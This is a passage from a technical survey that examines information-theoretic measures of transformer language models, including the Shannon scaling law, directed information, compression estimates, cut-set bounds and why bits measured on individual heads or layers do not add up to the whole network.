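| Fine-tuning, question answering | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.574 | 0.339 |
| Fine-tuning, code | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.732 | 0.634 |

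The Shannon law fits best under every kind of disturbance. But the asymmetric law comes close with seven constants and no information theory, so most of the Shannon law's advantage over Chinchilla comes from allowing the predicted loss to rise.

Predicting the losses of unseen models is a better test, because extra constants don't automatically improve those predictions. In the hardest such test, Ouyang and colleagues fitted each law to the five smaller Pythia models, using snapshots up to 180 billion tokens, and predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's losses between 180 billion and 307 billion tokens. The Shannon law's $R^2$ was 0.847, compared with 0.761 for the quantization law, 0.611 for the asymmetric law and 0.305 for Chinchilla. A six-constant version of the Shannon law had an $R^2$ of 0.673.

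These scores pool the predictions for all six noise levels. Pooling can make a high score easier to reach, although Ouyang and colleagues call it stricter than averaging separate scores. Losses are several times higher at 10 decibels than at 40, so a law fitted at each level can explain much of the pooled variation without predicting how the loss changes with size or training. All the laws have this advantage, so comparing them is still informative. The Shannon law does not always score highest. When the researchers used only the first eight snapshots of each model to predict the other eight, it scored 0.611 and the asymmetric law scored 0.805.

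### Is it a channel capacity?

The formula may be useful for planning training runs, but $C_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the reciprocal of a loss, not a capacity in Shannon's sense, which is the maximum of mutual information over input distributions. Ouyang and colleagues specify no input distribution and measure no mutual information. A model with a loss of 3 nats has a $C_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ of 0.33. Expressing the same loss as 4.3 bits would lower this to 0.23, whereas a Shannon capacity has a larger value in bits than in nats.

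The reciprocal also implies that a model with unlimited capacity would have zero loss. But even a perfect predictor's average loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text, because several words could often come next. The Chinchilla law includes a constant for this remaining uncertainty.

Channel capacity is a maximum, so giving a radio transmitter more power can't lower it, because the transmitter can leave the extra power unused. In the scaling law, however, more training tokens eventually lower the capacity, because they add noise as well as signal and the noise exponent $\delta$ is always larger than the signal exponent $\beta$. Even for models with no disturbance, $\delta$ is 0.745 and $\beta$ is 0.402. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that too much training eventually harms every model, but this prediction goes beyond the data, since the loss of the undisturbed models fell throughout.

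In a radio channel with noise spread evenly over all frequencies, noise power grows in proportion to bandwidth, and widening the band raises capacity towards a limit. In the scaling law, the capacity of a very large model is roughly proportional to $N^{\alpha-\gamma}$, so it falls with size when $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$. After fine-tuning on mathematics at a learning rate of 0.0001, the fitted values are $\gamma = 0.475$ and $\alpha = 0.321$. Both exponents are 1 in the radio formula, so the harmful effect of size comes from the fitted exponents and not from Shannon's theorem.

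The fitted constants also change from one test to the next. The bandwidth exponent $\alpha$ is 0.302 for the original Pythia models, 0.706 after fine-tuning on mathematics at the lowest learning rate, and 0.280 after fine-tuning at a learning rate 20 times higher. The models had the same numbers of parameters in all three cases. If parameters supplied a bandwidth, a different learning rate shouldn't change how bandwidth depends on them.

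It is also unclear what the channel carries. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as carrying information from the input text to the output text, but the signal in their formula is the amount of training data, and the model received that data earlier and stored it in its weights. *How much do language models memorize?* considers only this storage of training data in the weights. It defines capacity as an upper limit, in bits, on what a model can store about individual training samples, and estimates it from entropy measurements rather than a fitted loss curve. This is closer to Shannon's meaning of capacity, but it does not measure how much of a prompt reaches the output.

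### Directed information in generated text

Ordinary mutual information is misleading for a channel with feedback, such as a language model that takes its own output as input. Suppose a model generates two independent random bits, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, regardless of its prompt. Its first input $X_1$ is the prompt, and its second input $X_2$ is a copy of $Y_1$. The mutual information between the two inputs and the two outputs is 1 bit because $X_2$ and $Y_1$ are identical, but that bit passed from output to input, and no information passed from input to output.

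James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 to separate the two directions. Bai adopts it as the natural measure for language models:

$$I(X\to Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_1,\dots,X_k\,;\,Y_k\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the inputs so far reveal about the new output to someone who already knows the earlier outputs. In the example, both terms are 0. Massey proved that directed information never exceeds the mutual information between the full sequences, and that the two are equal if and only if the channel has no feedback.

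For a model that generates a response to a prompt $P$, the formula becomes simpler. After the first step, every new input is a token that the model has already generated, so the only thing the inputs can add to the earlier outputs is the prompt. With $Y_{1:k}$ standing for the first $k$ outputs, the sum is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(P;Y_k\mid Y_{1:k-1})=I(P;Y_{1:n}),$$

which is the ordinary mutual information between the prompt and the complete response. Suppose the subject in the prompt is singular or plural with equal probability, and the model draws the right verb with probability 0.9. The first token then carries 0.53 bit about the subject. If the model repeats the verb as its second token, that token also carries 0.53 bit when considered alone, but it adds nothing to the first. Directed information counts it once and stays at 0.53.

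This account includes every part of Shannon's model of communication. The random draw of each token is noise in his sense, since the same prompt can produce different responses. If the model always picked the most probable verb instead, it would transmit the full bit.

In principle, researchers can also calculate the quantity for a real model. For one response $y_{1:n}$ to a prompt $x$, Bai's "directed information density" comes to

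$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p(y_k\mid y_{1:k-1},x)}{p(y_k\mid y_{1:k-1})},$$

and its average over prompts and responses is the directed information. The model gives the numerator directly. The denominator is the probability of the same token when the prompt is unknown, which requires an average over all possible prompts. With a sample of $n$ equally likely prompts, the result can't exceed $\log_2 n$ bits, so measuring how much a long and unusual prompt contributes would take an enormous sample. The value also depends only on the probabilities of the outputs. Two networks with entirely different components would have the same directed information if they gave the same probabilities.

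Bai uses a related quantity to define the best possible vectors inside a model. With $X_{1:n}$ now the tokens of a text and $U_k$ the vector computed from the first $k$ of them, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k+1:n};U_k\mid U_{1:k-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information about future tokens the new vector adds to the earlier ones. The determinism problem applies here too, because even an untrained transformer's vectors almost always identify the text so far. They therefore contain all the information that text provides about its continuation, and the model reaches the maximum without training. To distinguish trained models from untrained ones, the definition would need to limit precision or the predictor, as the definition of usable information does.

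*L²M* measures how the mutual information between two adjoining blocks of natural language grows with their length, and derives a minimum rate of growth for a model's history state. This state consists of the stored variables through which earlier text can affect later predictions. The first block is the source, the history state is the channel and the rest of the model is the receiver. By the data processing inequality, if the second block depends on the first only through the state, the two blocks cannot share more information than the state contains. A transformer's state grows with the text because it stores keys and values for every token, whereas a state of fixed size eventually becomes too small. The result is a minimum requirement for any model and does not show what a particular model stores.

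### Training as lossy compression

Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that does not matter for some purpose, as an MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear. Conklin and colleagues argue that training does the same to text, keeping what helps to predict the continuation. Their account revives the information plane, this time for large language models. For a vector $Z$, they estimate two quantities:

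- "Complexity", $I(X;Z)$, is the information about the preceding text.
- "Expressivity", $I(Y;Z)$, is the information about the text that follows.

Full contexts almost never repeat, so $X$ is only the current token or the last two, three or four tokens, and $Y$ is the same number of following tokens.

The estimator used by Conklin and colleagues scales every vector to length 1 and compares it with 100 random points on a sphere. A softmax then gives each point a weight, with closer points getting more. Averaging these weights over all vectors gives a distribution over the points, and its entropy serves as $H(Z)$. The same calculation on only the vectors that share a token gives $H(Z\mid X)$, and the difference is the estimated mutual information. They divide by $\log 100$ to get a scale from 0 to 1, and average over all layers.

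They applied this method to training snapshots of OLMo2 models, using 10,000 texts from a general web collection. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the information about the following token rose first. Then, as the loss began to level off, the information about the current token fell slowly while the information about the following token held steady. When $X$ and $Y$ were three or four tokens long, both quantities fell in the second phase. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase and then oscillated without compressing much.

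Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data. Results from other model families fit this idea only with some adjustment. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 resembled the small OLMo2 model. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training. They attribute the Pythia results to a training set only 7.5% as large as the small OLMo2 model's, which they say left the smaller Pythia model with less to compress and the larger one undertrained. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

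The true mutual information did not follow these curves, because by the determinism argument a vector almost always contains the full entropy of the current token, both before and after training. The estimate is high when vectors for the same token point in similar directions and low when the surrounding words spread them out. The second phase therefore probably shows that context came to influence the vectors' directions more, relative to the token itself. This agrees with another of the paper's findings, that the current token accounts for a smaller share of the estimated information in the larger models. The same two phases appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with texts from two other collections, so the pattern does not depend on one setting of this estimator.

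### The compression bound

Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when its complexity equals its expressivity, meaning that all the information it keeps about the past is also information about the future. They measure how close a model is to this bound with the ratio of expressivity to complexity, $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which they call optimality. The final versions of many open-weight models were near the bound.

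The bound follows from the data processing inequality if the vector depends on the future text only through $X$. This is true when $X$ is the whole preceding text, but it can fail when $X$ is only the current token. For example, a text might consist of random bits in which every token repeats the one two places earlier, such as 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1. A vector containing only the previous token gives no information about the current token, so $I(X;Z)$ is 0, but it determines the next one, so $I(Y;Z)$ is 1 bit and the ratio is infinite. Some of the study's estimates for four tokens cross the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

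Even with the whole preceding text as $X$, the bound is usually loose. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that a code keeping only what is useful for prediction may still need more than one bit about the past for each bit about the future. They tried to compute the exact limit numerically, but the calculation did not converge for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. Being near the line is therefore weaker evidence of optimal compression than the name suggests.

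Whatever the ratio measures, it is related to how well models perform. Across 47 models from six families, Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following:

| Estimate from the model's vectors | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the following token | 0.08 |
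| Ratio of following to current | 0.52 |
| Information about whether people preferred a response | 0.76 |

The first three estimates use general web text, so they do not rely on knowledge of the benchmarks. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. Models from one family share data and training methods, so 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent comparisons. Conklin and colleagues report correlations that control for the number of parameters, but newer training methods could still improve both the ratio and the scores.

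The last estimate comes from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred response is often the more correct one. A model better at recognising correct answers would probably separate the two kinds of response more clearly and also score higher on benchmarks, so this correlation may reflect the model's knowledge more than its compression. On the instruction-following benchmark alone, the correlation was 0.39 for preference information and 0.07 for the compression ratio.

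## Why measurements on components do not add up to the whole

If a researcher puts a noise bottleneck on every attention head, as Murphy did, the sum of the bits passing through them is an upper limit on how much information the heads together carry about the input, but much less may reach the output. If the bits instead measure information about one particular target, such as the correct verb, the heads together can carry more than the sum.

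### Bits from parallel heads

Let $X$ be the input, and let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be noisy messages from two heads in the same layer. The chain rule, which El Gamal and Kim (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*, list among the basic properties of mutual information, gives

$$I(X;Z_1,Z_2)=I(X;Z_1)+I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1).$$

The last term is what the second message adds for someone who already has the first. If the noise in the two heads is independent, $Z_1$ gives no further help in predicting $Z_2$ to someone who knows $X$, so $H(Z_2\mid X,Z_1)=H(Z_2\mid X)$. For someone who doesn't know $X$, having $Z_1$ can only reduce the uncertainty about $Z_2$. Therefore

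$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=H(Z_2\mid Z_1)-H(Z_2\mid X)\le H(Z_2)-H(Z_2\mid X)=I(X;Z_2),$$

and the joint information is at most the sum. The same step extends the result to any number of heads.

Suppose two heads each copy whether the subject is plural, and each makes an error 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each head sends 0.53 bit, for a sum of 1.06 bits, which is more than the 1 bit needed to specify whether the subject is plural. Together the heads send 0.74 bit. The difference of 0.32 bit is the information the two messages share.

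Heads together cannot carry more information about the input than the sum of what they carry separately, provided their noise is independent. If the noise is shared, they can. Suppose one head outputs a random bit and another outputs the exclusive-or of that bit and a bit marking whether the noun is plural. Each output alone gives 0 bits about the plural, but the two together reveal it. An ordinary transformer has no noise, so the limit holds, but it is too loose to be useful. For example, if twelve heads each identify which of eight equally likely prompts was given, the sum is 36 bits, although the prompt contains only 3.

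For a target $Y$, the chain rule gives

$$I(Y;Z_1,Z_2)=I(Y;Z_1)+I(Y;Z_2)+I(Z_1;Z_2\mid Y)-I(Z_1;Z_2).$$

When $Y$ is the whole input, the third term is 0 because only independent noise is left. When $Y$ is one property of the input, the messages can still depend on each other after $Y$ is fixed, so the total can exceed the sum. In the exclusive-or example, with 10% errors in each head, each message gives 0 bits about the target and the pair gives 0.32 bits. The sum of the bits about the input, 1.06, is still an upper limit by the data processing inequality, but the limit is loose.

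Heads in successive layers need more care because the later head can read the earlier head's noise along with its signal. The random-bit example can then occur even if each head adds independent noise. Adding up the information each noisy message carries about its own head's output before the noise gives a valid limit. Murphy's penalty bounds each of these amounts, so the penalties can be summed over layers.

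### Information that later layers do not read

An attention head can write a full bit of information to the residual stream without affecting the prediction. This happens when it writes the bit along a direction that every later matrix reading from the stream maps to zero. Any measurement of the message gives 1 bit, but changing the message does not change the output unless the write is large enough to change the length of the whole vector, because normalisation then rescales everything else.

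*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) measures a graded version of this, called null occupancy. It finds the input directions that have very little effect on a matrix's output, and calculates how much of a coordinate's direction lies among them. A value near 1 means that the coordinate has almost no effect on the output. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares how much information about the next token can be extracted at each layer with a trained linear probe and with the model's own unembedding matrix.

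Interventions show more directly whether a model uses such information. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could recover a speaker's emotion from directions outside those that determine the answer. Replacing these directions changed the answer in at most about 2% more cases. The replacement covered only four dimensions, so emotion could still affect answers through others.

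Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a case where the relevant variables are known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket, the model has to know which open bracket came last. Probes on the residual stream could also estimate how deeply the current bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions for depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few directions for distance had almost none. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4.

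Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the network does read depth and distance. The second layer seems to use those directions to determine where to attend, after which they remain in the stream with little further effect. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a similar case, in which deleting the first attention layer's output from the stream did no harm once the next feed-forward layer had read it. Other information may be used only at a later token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies features that transformers compute even though an optimal predictor of the next token could do without them, such as the positions of game pieces that don't affect the next legal moves.

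### Layers that correct each other

Later layers can also remove what earlier ones wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only added new content or reinforced old content, the similarity would be zero or positive. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), it averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. If two contributions have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

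The pattern is learned, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down to test whether the later layer responds to it. The opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion.

They then calculated how the later layer responds to a small change along each direction of its input. A response of −1 cancels the change completely. The fifty strongest directions in the earlier layer's contribution accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The later layer's response was near −1 for many of these directions and near +0.5 for another group, so it cancels some parts of the contribution and strengthens others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that one layer adds several features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202",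 an early layer might add features for both "thousand" and "million".

A negative cosine similarity between two layers' outputs doesn't measure how many bits were lost. If one layer always added the same vector and the next always subtracted it, the similarity would be −1, though neither output would carry information about the prompt. Constant vectors are unlikely to fully explain the negative similarity, because a typical correction was about three standard deviations from the value expected if the two layers' outputs were unrelated. The later layer may also re-encode what it cancels. Still, if one component writes a bit and the next erases it, adding their separate measurements gives 2 bits even though none remain.

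GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. Many of the component studies described earlier used GPT-2, including Wang's removal experiments and most work on circuits, so their description of components adding to a shared stream may fit newer models less well.

### The cut-set bound

Even when later components read everything and nothing cancels, the connections limit how much information gets through. Suppose that in a small network, head A in block 1 and head B in block 2 both read from a source, B also reads from A, and the output reads from both heads. In each forward pass, the links can carry at most 3 bits from the source to A, 2 from the source to B, 1 from A to B, 1 from A to the output and 4 from B to the output. These capacities add up to 11 bits.

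A cut divides the network into a sending side, which contains the source, and a receiving side, which contains the output. Everything that reaches the output has to cross every cut, so the smallest total over all cuts is an upper limit:

| Sending side | Links that cross the cut | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 + 2 | 5 bits |
| Source and A | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 bits |
| Source and B | 3 + 4 | 7 bits |
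| Source, A and B | 1 + 4 | 5 bits |

At most 4 bits can get through this network, and it reaches that limit. A receives 2 bits from the source and sends one to the output and one to B, while B receives 2 more from the source and passes all 3 to the output. The max-flow min-cut theorem of 1956, which El Gamal and Kim present, shows that simple forwarding always reaches the limit if the links are noiseless and separate.

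Widening the B-to-output link from 4 bits to 400 would not change the limit, but widening the A-to-output link from 1 bit to 2 would raise it to 5. If B could send the output only 1 bit, the limit would fall to 2, however much the earlier links carried.

For noisy networks, Fong and Tan (2016), in *Strong Converse Theorems for Multimessage Networks with Tight Cut-Set Bound*, state the general bound. If $T$ is the sending side and $T^c$ the receiving side, the total rate $R$ across the cut satisfies

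$$R\le I(X_T;Y_{T^c}\mid X_{T^c}).$$

$X$ stands for what components transmit and $Y$ for what they receive. The right side of the bound is the information that the receiving components get about the sending components' signals, given what the receiving components transmit. In general, there may be no code that reaches this bound.

A transformer is more likely than a communication network to fall short of the limit set by the capacities of its components. Its heads all write to the same residual stream, where their outputs can interfere, and training has fixed what each component does with its input. Network information theory also assumes that a network can spread a message over many uses, whereas a transformer makes one prediction per pass.

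### One sampled token

The token is a narrow stage in text generation. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000$, or about 17 bits, and usually much less, because some tokens are far more likely than others. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 coordinates at 16 bits each, a ratio of about 2,700.

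That ratio overstates the difference in usable capacity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) puts the capacity of one vector at $d_{\mathrm{eff}}\log_2 B$ bits, where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can vary usefully and $B$ is the number of values a reader can distinguish in each. With 100 such coordinates and four values in each, a vector holds 200 bits, still 12 times as much as a token. For Llama 3.2-1B, whose vectors nominally hold 32,768 bits, Cho and colleagues estimated entropies below 700 bits.

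Text doesn't use its full capacity either. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the 110 to 281 bits an agent needed to remember in one benchmark would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. The shortest ordinary wording the model could read reliably took about 20 tokens per item in that memory.

Along with the sampled token, the keys and values kept from earlier positions also link one step to the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a state from one layer is available only to higher layers, so information has to pass through the token to return to the bottom of the network for more processing. They therefore trained billion-parameter models to feed the final vector back in along with the token. These models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and sometimes needed shorter written reasoning.

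This is good evidence that the narrow stage matters, but the feedback also lets the lowest layers use results from the highest ones, so some of the gain may not come from extra bits. Training takes more compute per token, too. With one of the tested schedules, the model processed each batch 1.28 times on average.

### What an end-to-end number leaves open

A whole-network measure avoids all these problems with addition because it counts only the information that reaches the output, but it has equally serious limits. Suppose a model's response carries 0.53 bit about whether the subject was plural. A head that misreads the noun 10% of the time would produce this result. So would a perfect internal copy followed by a random choice of verb that is wrong 10% of the time, or two successive stages that each make 5.3% errors. The end-to-end measurement is the same for all three mechanisms, though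 each needs a different repair.

Trained networks do differ in this way. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small transformer to make a verb agree with its subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. All four reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced three to chance but not the fourth, which presumably used another route. The sorting study found two competing algorithms for the same task, only one of which worked on longer lists. A measurement on lists of the training length would not show which algorithm a model relied on, so it could not predict whether the model would fail on longer ones.

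An end-to-end rate also doesn't show where in the network a behaviour happens. In the bracket experiment, near-perfect accuracy shows only that the model finds the matching bracket. To find out where, Sharma and colleagues corrupted the input and then restored the original vector at one stage of the network. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct answers, and restoring it just after recovered all of them. The retrieval therefore happens in that attention layer.

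The same difficulty arises for anyone who wants to improve a network. A researcher who knows only that the small network above transmits 4 bits has no reason to widen the link from A to the output rather than the one from B. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that early in the training of Pythia-1B, part of the high prediction loss came from the unembedding matrix and not from the vectors it received. Decoding the vectors from training step 256 with the matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.5 nats. The total loss at step 256 was not enough to identify this source.

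Averages can also hide rare behaviour. If one prompt in a million triggers an unusual kind of response, knowing whether a response is of this kind gives on average only 0.00002 bits of information about the prompt, which is too little for any practical estimate of an end-to-end rate to detect. An average over one component's messages would have the same problem, but a researcher who knows of a few such prompts can look for the components that respond to them.

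### Removing components as a test

Removing a component and measuring the change in the output relates that component to the whole model. It can show that a head with a high information score doesn't matter, or that one with a low score does. But the effects of removal don't add up either. For the two heads that copy the plural with 10% errors, removing one reduces the information by 0.21 bit, and removing both reduces it by 0.74 bit. In the noisy exclusive-or example, removing either head eliminates the full 0.32 bit, so the separate losses add up to twice the total.

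Layers may also compensate for one another. When Patrawala and colleagues deleted one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, most strongly in the early layers. Deletion puts the model in a state it doesn't normally enter, so the mechanism may differ from the one behind corrections in ordinary use.

The result also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani, whose circuits of heads and feed-forward layers were hardly specific to a task, repeated their tests with single neurons. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. They then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. With one of their two scoring methods, the results were:

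| Units | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Neurons are much more specific to a task than large components, but the neurons that matter mostly differ from one example to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. Whole feed-forward layers explain part of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink. Addition was an exception, since removing the components found only for addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

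The scoring method affected the resulting circuit more than the task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The number of bits attributed to "the circuit" therefore depends on how researchers found it and how finely they divided the network.

### Tracking which inputs can reach a position

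*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual heads and derives predictions about the whole network. For each position and layer, its framework keeps a set of input positions whose contents a later component could still recover. At first, each position's set contains only that position. Under the main rule, each head then adds the set of the position it attends to most. If "cabinet" attends most to "keys", its set becomes {keys, cabinet}. With $h$ heads per layer, a set can hold at most $(h+1)^L$ positions after $L$ layers. Other rules cover heads that average the whole input or always read the same positions.

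Recovering a larger set is harder. To recover $m$ tokens of $d$ numbers each from a vector of width $E$ with error $\varepsilon$, the framework puts the number of feed-forward parameters, up to a constant, at

$$\varepsilon^{\,1-md/E}.$$

If each token consists of two numbers, the width is 24 and the error is 0.01, this factor is 1 for 12 tokens, 10,000 for 36 tokens and 100 million for 60 tokens. Because of this penalty, the framework does not imply that every vector usefully contains the whole prompt, whereas exact mutual information would.

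Yu and colleagues tested this on a task that sums the results of $D$ searches, each for the best-matching pair among 64 tokens. One head can compare every token with every other, so the framework predicts that the first layer needs $D$ heads. For $D$ from 2 to 6, two-layer transformers with $D$ heads in each layer had errors of around 0.00001, where guessing the average gives an error of 1. With one head fewer in either layer, errors were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

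They also tested a search for the best group of three tokens, a task that the framework predicts becomes too hard for any fixed transformer as the input grows. For all three model sizes, the error exceeded 0.85 with 16 tokens and approached 1 beyond 32. But the framework's formula gives no meaningful minimum number of parameters at these lengths. With 64 tokens, two layers and a width of 24, it requires about $\varepsilon^{0.94}$ parameters, which is less than one. The failures may therefore come from training difficulties.

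Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the rules from artificial tasks and that the framework applies only when the number of relevant tokens stays fixed as the input grows. The framework also counts positions rather than bits, and it shows what a network could recover but not what the network uses.

### The measures side by side

Many of these measures share names such as "information" or "capacity" but concern different random variables, and some involve none at all.

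| Measure | Unit of analysis | Random variables | What the number means | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | One row of attention weights | A position drawn with the weights as probabilities, for one input | How widely the head spreads its attention | The values, and how the output varies between inputs |
| Noise penalty on a head | One head | The head's output and its noisy message | Upper limit on the bits sent, in the network with noise | Whether later layers use the message |
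| Count of possible outputs | One head | Any input, as the limit holds for all of them | The most bits the head could send | What it sends on real text |
| Usable information | One vector or layer | A chosen property and the vector | What the best predictor of a given kind could learn | Whether the network learns it too |
| Entropy of a decoded prediction | One vector | The next token, for one prompt | How undecided the decoded prediction is | Whether it is right, and what later layers will do |
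| Persistent synergy | Two heads | Their output lengths at successive tokens | Joint predictability of the lengths, under a chosen redundancy rule | Direction of the outputs, and any external target |
| Routing information | One router | The token and the selected expert | How much the selection reveals about the token | What the experts compute |
| Null occupancy | One coordinate and one matrix | None | How far the matrix ignores the coordinate | How much is written there |
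| Coupling coefficient (Wang) | Two components | None | How well their directions align | What passes between them on any text |
| Effect of removal | One component or group | The inputs, and the outputs with and without it | How much the output depends on it | Bits sent, and backup by other components |
| InfoFlow set | One position after one layer | None | Which input positions remain recoverable | Number of bits, and actual use |
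| Cut-set bound | All links across a cut | Signals sent and received across it | Upper limit on the end-to-end rate | Whether the network reaches the limit |
| Capacity in the Shannon Scaling Law | Whole model | None | Reciprocal of a predicted test loss | Any mutual information |
| Directed information | Whole model | The prompt and the generated tokens | How much the response reveals about the prompt | Everything inside the network |
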